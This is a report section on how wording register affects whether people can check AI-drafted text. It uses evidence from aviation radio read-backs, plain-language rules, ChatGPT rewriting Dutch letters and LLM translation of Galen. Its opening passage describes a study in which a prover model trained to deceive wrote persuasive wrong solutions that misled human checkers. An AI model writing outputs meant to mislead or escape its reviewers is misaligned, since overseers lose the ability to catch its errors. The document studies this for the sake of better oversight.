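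Human checkers working under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. This result is the best evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make text less legible, although it concerns finished solutions, not private reasoning.

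The model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. People also became worse at judging the solutions written to deceive, so training a writer against a reader can produce persuasive errors as well as clear explanations. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are easier to find in school maths than in contract drafting.

It is unclear how well this kind of training would work for today's models. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about whether training a model to be honest or to reason more transparently would change its behaviour in real use or only in training.

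A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give its work to a separate checker. According to the Anthropic guide, verifiers that have not seen the earlier work tend to do better than a model criticising itself. Such a verifier doesn't know the labels the first model coined, so it might notice when a report makes no sense without them. But a strong AI verifier may be able to guess what "path B" means when a pharmacist can't. OpenAI's verifier was useful partly because it was weak, so a developer who wants reports that people can check may need a checker that gets confused as easily as they do.

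## Air traffic radio, a formal register built to expose errors

Claude Mythos 5's card-puzzle shorthand was hard to check because nobody else had learned it. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use a shorthand that outsiders struggle to follow, but both sides learn the same one. It keeps messages short and unambiguous, and a compulsory reply gives them a chance to catch misunderstandings. This suggests that formal wording doesn't always hide errors.

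### A few hundred words with one meaning each

Wynne and Emery, in *A glimpse into the expert lexicon* (2026), put the vocabulary of aviation English at 300 to 400 words. Each word has a single meaning, and speakers may not substitute synonyms. A controller who wants a pilot to climb to 4,000 feet and remain there says "climb and maintain four thousand", never "climb and stay at four thousand". The grammar is also simple. "Cleared to land" can come before or after the runway number, because each phrase makes sense on its own.

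The fixed words matter because so many messages contain numbers. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) quotes a controller who told two aircraft in turn to fly heading 270 (due west). The second pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller thought the pilot was giving his old and new headings, but he was leaving 31,000 feet for 27,000, and his descent brought him too close to another aircraft. The standard words for a heading or a descent would have exposed the mistake.

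Pilots must reply to an instruction by repeating its important parts, which is called a read-back. *Read-back or Hear-back* quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which gives the purpose as "to obtain confirmation of correct reception". The controller must then listen for discrepancies. Under US rules, controllers are mainly responsible for making sure the read-back is correct, according to AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*.

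### One altitude caught and another missed

Suppose a controller tells a flight to "climb and maintain one two thousand" and the pilot answers "climb one three thousand". This exchange is adapted from a list of typical errors in Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*. The controller hears "three" where she said "two" and repeats the instruction. The pilot then reads back "one two thousand", correcting the error before the aircraft climbs to the wrong altitude.

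In practice, controllers can miss errors in a read-back. In a report quoted by Cardosi and colleagues, controllers in heavy traffic told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, turn right after leaving 3,000, head for a navigation point and keep to 250 knots. The pilot read back the first altitude as "13" and the second as "2". The controllers caught the wrong altitude for the turn but missed the "13". Correcting one error may have made them feel that they had finished checking.

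Cardosi and colleagues think the most basic reason for such misses is expectation. More than 99% of read-backs are correct, so controllers tend to hear the read-back they expect. Pilots do this too. One wrote that after 27 years of flying it was "becoming easier to 'hear' things" that weren't in the instruction. A pharmacist who sees BD where the prescription has OD makes much the same mistake.

### What a non-standard word did to pilots' memory

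Wynne and Emery tested how much pilots depend on the standard words. They played radio messages over control-tower noise to 42 pilots and 54 people who knew no aviation English. Forty of the messages used standard phraseology, such as "Remain this frequency". Another 40 replaced part of it with everyday English, such as "Stay on this frequency". After each message, a word appeared on the screen, and the listener pressed a key to say whether the message had contained it. The table shows how often people answered wrongly.

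| Message | Word on the screen | Pilots | Untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | In the message | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Standard | Not in the message | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Non-standard | In the message | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| Non-standard | Not in the message | 8.3% | 7.9% |

When tested on words they had just heard, pilots failed to recognise non-standard words more than twice as often as standard ones. The untrained group's error rate was only three percentage points higher for non-standard words. These words were shorter and much more common in ordinary English, which might make them less memorable, but both groups heard the same recordings.

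The formula for d' can combine the two kinds of answer, although here it measures memory for words and not the ability to find errors. For pilots who heard a standard message,

d' = z(0.939) − z(0.091) ≈ 2.88

After a non-standard message, the pilots' d' was 2.39. The untrained group scored 2.63 and 2.39. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that pilots remembered messages better than other people only when the wording was standard.

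The wording did not reliably affect the pilots' speed. They took about 1.7 seconds to answer in every condition, and were slightly faster when the word had been in the message. The untrained group took only about a second, and recognised everyday words (0.93 seconds) faster than standard ones (1.02). Pilots may have taken more care, which could explain part of their advantage on standard messages. The researchers excluded 13 of the original 55 pilots for very slow responses or technical errors, but only one of the 55 untrained people.

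Wynne and Emery conclude that expertise helps pilots detect unusual phraseology. That goes a little beyond the experiment, because nobody asked the pilots to detect anything. A pilot who didn't recognise "stay" may have noticed the odd word and lost track of the message, or he may have unknowingly converted the word to "remain" and remembered the meaning, which would be harmless in a cockpit.

Showing pilots "remain" after they had heard "stay" would help to separate these explanations, since a pilot who had converted "stay" to "remain" might wrongly claim to have heard "remain". The paper describes the test this way, but its list of materials pairs "Stay on this frequency" with the unrelated word "due", so the error rates can't show which explanation is right.

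The experiment shows that experts are sensitive to departures from their register, but not that they catch false statements made in perfect phraseology, because the non-standard messages were mostly odd ways of giving sensible instructions. Testing that would require messages like "descend and maintain three thousand" for an aircraft that should go no lower than 5,000 feet.

Controllers do miss errors of this kind. Cardosi and colleagues studied 386 incidents that pilots and controllers had reported voluntarily between 1991 and 1996. In most reports in one group of 73, a controller gave the wrong instruction, the pilot repeated it accurately, and the controller didn't notice the mistake. The read-back gave the controller a second chance to hear it, but the exchange sounded exactly like a correct one. We can't calculate a detection rate from these reports because people seldom report errors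 corrected on the spot.

### How many wrong read-backs controllers catch

Recordings of ordinary radio traffic give better estimates, at least for errors pilots make when repeating an instruction. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017), included in the table, covers ten hours of radio from aircraft flying between airports.

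| Source | Read-back errors | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cardosi and colleagues, summary of 1990s recordings | Under 1% | 34% on average |
| Lennertz and colleagues, recordings from 2016 | 0.8% | 22% |
| Prinzo and colleagues, recordings from 2003–04 | 6.2% (1.3% on a lenient count) | Most |

In the 1990s recordings, controllers corrected 89% of the errors made on frequencies for aircraft flying between airports, but only 50% of those on frequencies for taxiing aircraft. Workload may explain the difference, though the recordings don't show what else the controllers were doing. The 22% from Kansas City is two errors out of nine, so the true share could be from about 3% to 60%.

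Prinzo and colleagues recorded radio traffic at five of the busiest US facilities for arriving and departing aircraft. Under their strict count, nearly two thirds of the errors were omissions, such as a pilot repeating a heading's numbers without the word "heading". A controller could reasonably let many of these pass. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reports that 92% of errors went uncorrected in what seems to be the same study.

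If that figure is right, controllers corrected about 55 of the 688 faulty read-backs. The lenient count implies about 145 more serious errors. Even if every correction concerned one of those, controllers corrected only

55 ÷ 145 ≈ 38%

This is well below the 60% that Cardosi and colleagues report for the same type of air traffic control. However, controllers can also watch the aircraft on radar, and some may have seen that the pilot was doing the right thing.

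Few missed errors lead to anything serious. Chen and colleagues estimate that US airport towers have one runway incursion, where an aircraft is on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 read-back errors that controllers miss. The estimate relies on several rough assumptions, but a low rate is plausible because many pilots who misspeak presumably still follow the original instruction.

In the 1990s figures, controllers caught about two thirds of the errors, whereas doctors in the simulation with AI-drafted replies caught one third. But controllers have a much easier task, because they have just spoken the correct version themselves.

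### "No gyro"

On December 16, 2012, a private pilot flying alone in a small Piper aircraft approached Fayetteville, North Carolina, in low cloud. A pump had failed, disabling the gyroscopic instruments that show whether the wings are level and which way the aircraft is heading. A pilot can manage without them when the horizon is visible, but can easily lose control in cloud.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the pilot told one controller that he seemed to have "lost some gyros". The transcript doesn't show that this controller passed the information on. After a failed approach, the pilot told a second controller that he was "currently no gyro" and wanted to go to another airport, where the weather was clear.

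The controller agreed, then saw the aircraft's altitude changing erratically and asked whether the pilot was okay. He replied that he was "not okay right now". The controller asked whether he wanted to come into Fayetteville, and he started to answer but didn't finish. The controller guided him back into the cloud for another approach. The pilot lost control and died in the crash.

Both controllers told investigators they thought the remark about gyros meant the pilot could not hold a heading. CFI Notebook's *No Gyro Approach* describes a standard procedure for aircraft whose heading instruments have failed, in which the controller watches the radar and tells the pilot when to start and stop each turn. The second controller tried such turns. The familiar procedure may have made "no gyro" sound like a navigation problem with a known solution, but the pilot was also struggling to keep the aircraft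 level.

A read-back would not have exposed this misunderstanding, because the controller could have repeated "no gyro" perfectly. If he had instead asked, "So you can't hold a heading, but you can keep the wings level?" the pilot could have corrected him.

The register's words for an emergency are "Mayday" and "Pan-Pan", and the pilot used neither. But US rules required controllers to treat a doubtful case as an emergency even without those words, and anyone could understand "not okay". The NTSB named the pilot's loss of control as the main cause, with the failed pump and the controllers' inadequate help and training as contributing factors, so the accident is weak evidence about wording alone. Wynne and Emery cite it as an example of the danger of non-standard language. They mistakenly place it in South Carolina, where the flight began, and nothing in the style of their sentence would alert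 a reader to the error.

### What contracts and official letters lack

Aviation phraseology and legal prose are both formal and hard for outsiders, but a radio instruction comes in short units that a listener can check one at a time, whereas a contract can interrupt a condition with a long definition. Prinzo and colleagues found errors in 3.8% of read-backs when the controller's message covered one topic, such as a heading, and in 25.7% when it covered four. Some of this increase may reflect workload, since message length mattered only for arriving aircraft, whose pilots are busy preparing to land.

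Brevity doesn't help if the controller speaks too fast. Cardosi and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which the same controller gave the same complex instructions at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5% of them led to a read-back error or a request to repeat, compared with 12% at 210 words a minute.

Giving each term a single meaning also helps prevent misunderstandings. A pilot and a controller have both learned what "maintain" requires, whereas two companies can sign a contract with different ideas of what "consequential damages" covers and not find out until they are in court. But as "no gyro" shows, people can know the same term and still disagree about what follows from it.

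The required reply, or read-back, may matter most, since it reveals a misunderstanding while there is still time to fix it. An official letter requires no such reply, so the recipient can misread a deadline without the sender ever knowing. Skipped read-backs contributed to a quarter of the errors in the incident reports. One copilot, who thought full read-backs cluttered the frequency, answered "Roger" to an instruction to enter the runway. The instruction was meant for another aircraft, and a plane about to land had to abandon its approach.

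A small vocabulary makes it easier to compare a pilot's reply with the controller's instruction, perhaps even by machine. Chen and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE proposed software that would recognise both speakers' words and warn the controller of a mismatch. They found this difficult even with so few standard terms. Pilots at New York's Kennedy airport often reordered or shortened instructions in ways that controllers accepted. A system that flagged every difference would therefore raise too many false alarms.

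Wynne and Emery note that a vocabulary of a few hundred words can cover only so many situations. Werfelman (2012), in *Putting It Into Words*, reports that non-standard phraseology "routinely" causes misunderstandings, but a pilot with an unusual problem may have no standard phrase for it. Contracts and official decisions deal with unusual circumstances much more often, so their writers could more easily adopt short units and ask for a reply than limit themselves to 400 words.

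## How a model should choose its register

A language model may write for a tenant, a surgeon and a tax official within the same minute, so it has to choose its wording each time, often without knowing who will check the result. Pilots and controllers, by contrast, share one register for most of what they say. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers have written rules relevant to this choice. Most are meant to help people understand a text, which is not quite the same as helping them find its errors.

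### Rules for plain language

The US *Plain Writing Act of 2010* requires federal agencies to write plainly in documents that people need to get a benefit, file taxes or comply with a federal requirement. It defines plain writing as writing that is "clear, concise, well-organized" and suited to the subject and the intended audience. An agency writing to pharmacists can therefore use terms it would have to explain to patients. The Act has little force because nobody can take an agency to court for breaking it.

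Congress left regulations out of the Plain Writing Act of 2010, so an agency can write a rule in legal prose and explain it in a plain leaflet. Someone who reads only the leaflet won't notice if the two disagree. A model that summarises a contract in plain words creates the same risk.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a plain language standard with four principles: readers should get what they need, find it easily, understand it easily and use it easily. ISO's *Plain language* (2025), the part on legal communication, applies these principles to documents that may have several audiences and a legally required structure. ISO advises writers to choose "familiar, legally accurate words", layer information for different readers and take care with templates. ISO's *Plain language* (2026) extends the standard to science writing, for readers from young students to government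 decision-makers.

ISO also advises writers to use the same term for the same concept throughout. This is probably the standard's most useful advice for a reviewer. If a contract mentions "the fee", "the charge" and "the price", she has to work out whether these are three sums or one before she can check any of them.

### Advice that a doctor can check

The US drug regulator's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) comes closer to a rule about checking. It explains which software for health professionals is not legally a medical device and so is not regulated as one. The software must meet four criteria. Under the fourth, one of its purposes must be to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.

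Suppose a program recommends apixaban once a day for a patient with atrial fibrillation. To meet the fourth criterion, FDA suggests that the developer describe in plain language how it built and tested the program. The program should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing or unexpected in the record. The doctor should be able to identify the sources, such as a clinical guideline with its date or version. If the source were the drug's label, she could open it and see that apixaban should be taken twice a day.

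FDA asks developers to rely on information whose meaning the intended user can be expected to understand, but it doesn't ask them to avoid clinical terms. It also warns against information overload and recommends putting the facts that matter most to the decision first, with further detail available. In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. This seems right, since better wording can't help a reviewer who has no time to check.

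The guidance is not binding. FDA based these recommendations on its experience evaluating such software. That is a reasonable basis for advice, but we can't infer from it how many more errors doctors would catch by following the recommendations.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec, a long set of rules the company has published, its "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation in the company's own apps.

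The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 instructs the model to give focused, concise answers with brief caveats and no more formatting than clarity requires. It also instructs the model to use accurate medical and psychological terminology where relevant. On legal and financial questions, the model should avoid confident recommendations and provide the facts people need to make their own decisions.

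The instruction about facts resembles FDA's fourth criterion, because someone who has the facts can check a conclusion. Conciseness may make this checking harder. When a user asks for an explanation, the prompt allows the first answer to be a high-level summary, which suits a curious reader but means a reviewer has to ask for the details. In its later guide for developers using Fable 5, Anthropic tells them to put clarity before brevity when the two conflict.

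Anthropic has released several newer models since April. It also notes that changes to these prompts don't apply to companies that build on Claude through its programming interface, so a hospital or law firm that builds its own tool has to decide for itself how the model should word its answers.

### Reasons to keep professional terms

A technical term can make a claim precise enough to check. One of the FDA's examples of medical information is a radiology report stating that "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present". A second radiologist can look at the images and disagree with the category. If a model rewrites the sentence as "there is a suspicious area", she has much less to disagree with, because the phrase could also describe a category 5 lesion.

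Terms also help readers look things up. An employer in the Netherlands who wants to claim maternity benefit for an employee has to apply for a "WAZO benefit". A letter that mentions only "money from the government" would be easier to read but harder to act on or check against the official rules.

Courts have already settled the meaning of some legal phrases, and a substitute might lead to a new dispute over meaning. Some documents must also follow a set form, as ISO acknowledges for legal texts. If a model ignored the form, somebody would have to rewrite its draft, and each rewrite could introduce an error.

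There is little evidence for the common claim that professional wording is faster for experts. The claim is plausible, and abbreviations certainly save space, but standard radio phrases did not make the pilots in Wynne and Emery's experiment reliably faster.

### Whether easy texts make readers overconfident

Plain wording might also make readers too sure of themselves. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster. Seventy-three people in Germany imagined that a friend with a health problem had asked them whether a claim was true, such as the claim that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read real articles about the research, some from publications for experts, such as Springer Medizin, and others from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*.

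After reading a popular article, people agreed more with its claim, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that simplified accounts may give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture", according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

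The articles for experts differed from the popular ones in vocabulary and also kept more of the technical detail. Readers may have been overconfident because the popular articles left out complications. If so, the remedy is to include those complications in plain words.

Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, varied the amount of jargon in a text that 1,192 people read online. Avoiding jargon made the text's author seem more honest and better-intentioned, and the study did not find the harmful effects that earlier studies had reported. This is better evidence about jargon itself than Scharrer's experiment, because the sample was much larger and the comparison closer. But it doesn't settle the matter, because Cruz and Lombrozo's participants were more inclined to ask an expert after reading jargon.

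The two results are compatible if the danger comes from leaving out detail. In that case, a model could safely drop most jargon as long as it kept the qualifications. But neither study asked anyone to find an error, and the effect Fick and colleagues found could make reviewing harder, because reviewers may be more reluctant to object to what someone has written if they think he is honest and means well.

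### ChatGPT and three professional editors

Simplifying a text can also change what it says. In *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?*, Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026) asked three editors, each with more than 20 years' experience, to turn each of four Dutch business letters into "a good letter". The researchers then had ChatGPT rewrite the same letters with three prompts. One specified B1, an intermediate level on the European scale of language proficiency. Another listed eight steps that imitated how the editors worked and included a B1 check.

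| Version | Average clause length (words) | Did the researchers report factual errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 9.9 | Not applicable |
| Editors | 8.5 | No |
| ChatGPT, "reader-friendly" | 10.4 | Yes |
| ChatGPT, B1 level | 7.2 | No |
| ChatGPT, eight steps | 8.2 | Yes |

The vaguest prompt produced longer clauses than the originals had. The B1 prompt did best, perhaps because it gave the model a definite target. However, ChatGPT rewrote each letter only once per prompt, so chance could explain some of the differences. The researchers ran the tests in late 2023 and early 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

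The longest letter told an employer what to do when an employee goes on maternity leave. ChatGPT's "reader-friendly" version began by congratulating the employer on "the upcoming expansion of your team", a phrase that normally refers to hiring. The original also explained that if the employee is ill in certain weeks before the birth, the sick days are deducted from her leave. ChatGPT's version said that illness in those weeks "may affect the length" of the leave, which is true but leaves a reviewer almost nothing to check.

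ChatGPT also garbled a deadline. The original letter allowed the employer to apply between four and two weeks before the leave starts, but the new one gave two final dates, one four weeks before the start and the other two weeks before it. Janssen and colleagues discuss this version's faults in some detail but don't mention the contradictory deadline, although nothing in its vocabulary could have hidden it.

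They describe the editors' versions as free from errors, which also seems too generous. One editor, Ann, left out the advice to agree on a return date and contract hours. She also dropped the condition that an absence before the leave must result from pregnancy-related complaints. The original didn't say who decides which benefit the employee gets, but Ann wrote "we determine". The sender is an occupational health company, while a separate agency pays the benefits, so "we" is probably wrong. Plain-language guides have good reason to favour active verbs, but an active verb needs a subject, and a writer who doesn't know the right one may guess.

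Ann's letter reads well, and a reviewer who saw only her version would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing. These problems appear only when someone compares the two letters line by line, so a model that simplifies a document should also give the reviewer the original.

### Rare terms in Galen's drug recipes

The opposite problem arises when a model has to use technical terms that it barely knows. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten passages came from a work of medical theory and ten from a book of drug recipes that had no published English translation. Specialists marked the errors without knowing which model had produced each translation.

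| | Medical theory | Drug recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 30 | 30 |
| Average quality score (out of 100) | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Critical errors | 5 | 57 |
| Share of all errors that concerned terminology | 44% | 75% |

Of the 57 critical errors in the recipes, 49 were in three passages. The two worst passages were full of mineral and plant names. More than 40% of their vocabulary was rare in or absent from a 10-million-word collection of ancient Greek, compared with less than 25% in every other passage. Even scholars are unsure what some of these terms mean, but the models also failed on words with clear English equivalents, such as the words for sage and papyrus.

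Across the ten recipe passages, the correlation between the share of rare words and the quality score was −0.97. Without the two worst passages, it was −0.71 and no longer statistically significant. Counting rare words therefore looks like a good way to find the worst passages but a less reliable way to rank the rest.

The bad translations could still get good automatic scores. The specialists gave ChatGPT's version of one passage 0 out of 100, with 13 critical errors. COMET, an automatic measure trained on people's judgements of translations, gave it 73, compared with an average of 77 for the eight less difficult recipe passages. An organisation that relied on COMET to decide which translations needed an expert would probably not have sent this one for review.

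Zainaldin and colleagues suggest that a model could keep an uncertain term in its original form and add a best guess in brackets, as human translators of these texts do. A recipe might call for "chalcitis [a copper compound?]". They haven't tested this, and they discouraged it in their prompt by asking for "only the English translation, no explanations". Some of the false confidence in the translations may therefore come from that prompt.

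The same device could help in other fields. If Med-Gemini's report had read "basilar [basal?] ganglia", the reviewers would have looked at the wrong word. But a model won't mark an error when its confidence in the wrong term is high, and a reviewer might then trust the unmarked terms more. Software that flags every rare word doesn't depend on the model's confidence, although it would also flag many correct terms. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore the flags if they appeared on every mention of a correct drug name such as apixaban.

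### One clause in four forms

A model could write a draft in professional register, in plain language, or in both side by side. It could also write plain sentences that keep the necessary terms and quote a source for each claim. An invented example shows how an error might look in each form.

A landlord and a tenant have agreed on a list of lease terms. Item 7 is "Tenant may leave after year 3 on at least six months' notice." The model drafts the clause and writes "not more than" instead of "not less than".

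| Form | Clause | Where the error is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Professional register | "At any time after the third anniversary of the Commencement Date, the Tenant may determine this Lease by serving on the Landlord not more than six months' written notice." | The word "more" |
| Plain language | "After three years, you can end this lease by writing to the landlord. You can give up to six months' notice." | The consequence, since a day's notice would be enough |
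| Side by side | The professional clause, next to "After three years, you can end this lease by giving at least six months' notice in writing." | The contradiction between the two versions |
| Plain claims with terms and sources | "At any time after the third anniversary of the Commencement Date, the Tenant may end this Lease by giving the Landlord up to six months' written notice. [Agreed terms, item 7: 'at least six months' notice']" | The contradiction between the clause and the quotation |

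A property lawyer might notice "more" at once, or she might see the word she expects, like the pharmacist who reads BD for OD. A tenant reading the professional version could easily take "determine" to mean "decide", when here it means "end".

The plain version makes the consequence easier to see. A landlord who reads "up to six months" may well ask what the minimum is, but the tenant has less reason to ask because the mistake is in her favour. The plain version also creates a small problem by replacing the Commencement Date with "after three years". If the lease sets that date at March 1 and the tenant moves in on April 1, she may count from the wrong day.

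The side-by-side version exposes the error only because its plain half came from the agreed terms. If the model had translated its own faulty clause, both halves would say "up to six months" and the match would falsely reassure the reviewer. A second model that hasn't seen the clause could write the plain half, much like a pilot's read-back. The reviewer could also write it herself, since explaining a text in one's own words can expose gaps in it. Either way, the parties need to know which version is binding. The reader also has twice as much to read, and an expert may stop reading the half that seems meant for someone else.

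The fourth form puts the relevant words next to the claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember the deal. The model must quote those words exactly, because if it paraphrased item 7, it could make the same mistake twice. It could also invent the quotation, as happened in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, but a simple program can check whether a quoted phrase appears in a file.

### What is tested and what is only argued

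No published experiment seems to have compared these four forms by planting the same errors in each. The evidence for each one is indirect.

| Form | Tested | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Professional register | Pilots remember standard phrases better than everyday ones. Lawyers understand dense contracts less well than simplified ones. | Experts notice errors more easily in familiar wording. |
| Plain language | Lawyers and laypeople understand simplified contracts better. Studies disagree about whether easy science texts make readers overconfident. | People who understand a clause will notice that it is wrong. |
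| Side by side | None of the studies described here tested it. | A mismatch between the versions will expose the error. |
| Plain claims with terms and sources | AI reviewers caught 87% of overstated claims about papers when they checked each paper separately. | Human reviewers will read the quoted sources and catch more errors. |

On this evidence, the fourth form seems the best default for a draft that somebody has to check, mainly because it relies least on how the reader reacts to style. Jargon impresses some people and irritates others, but "up to six months" contradicts "at least six months" for every reader. The form also suits cases where the model has no information about its reader. In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to make a reasonable attempt when a request leaves out minor details, rather than question the user first, so the model will often have to guess who will check the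 draft.

There are exceptions. Where a profession prescribes the wording, as on aviation radio, the model should use it and put any sources elsewhere. Instructions for a patient should be in plain language but keep the drug's name and dose, and the clinician who approves them should see the medical order they came from. An "early draft" label could accompany any of the four forms and would take almost no effort to add, provided the text really is an early draft.

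The model also needs a way to decide which terms are necessary. It could keep a term if the reader needs it to look something up, like "WAZO", or if a plain substitute would make the claim less exact, like "BI-RADS category 4". Otherwise it should replace the term with what it stands for.

The phrase "pharmacokinetic profile" in the apixaban draft fails both tests. Without it, the model would have to write something like "Once a day is enough because half of the drug is gone after about 12 hours", and even a patient might wonder why that is a reason to wait another 12 hours before the next dose.
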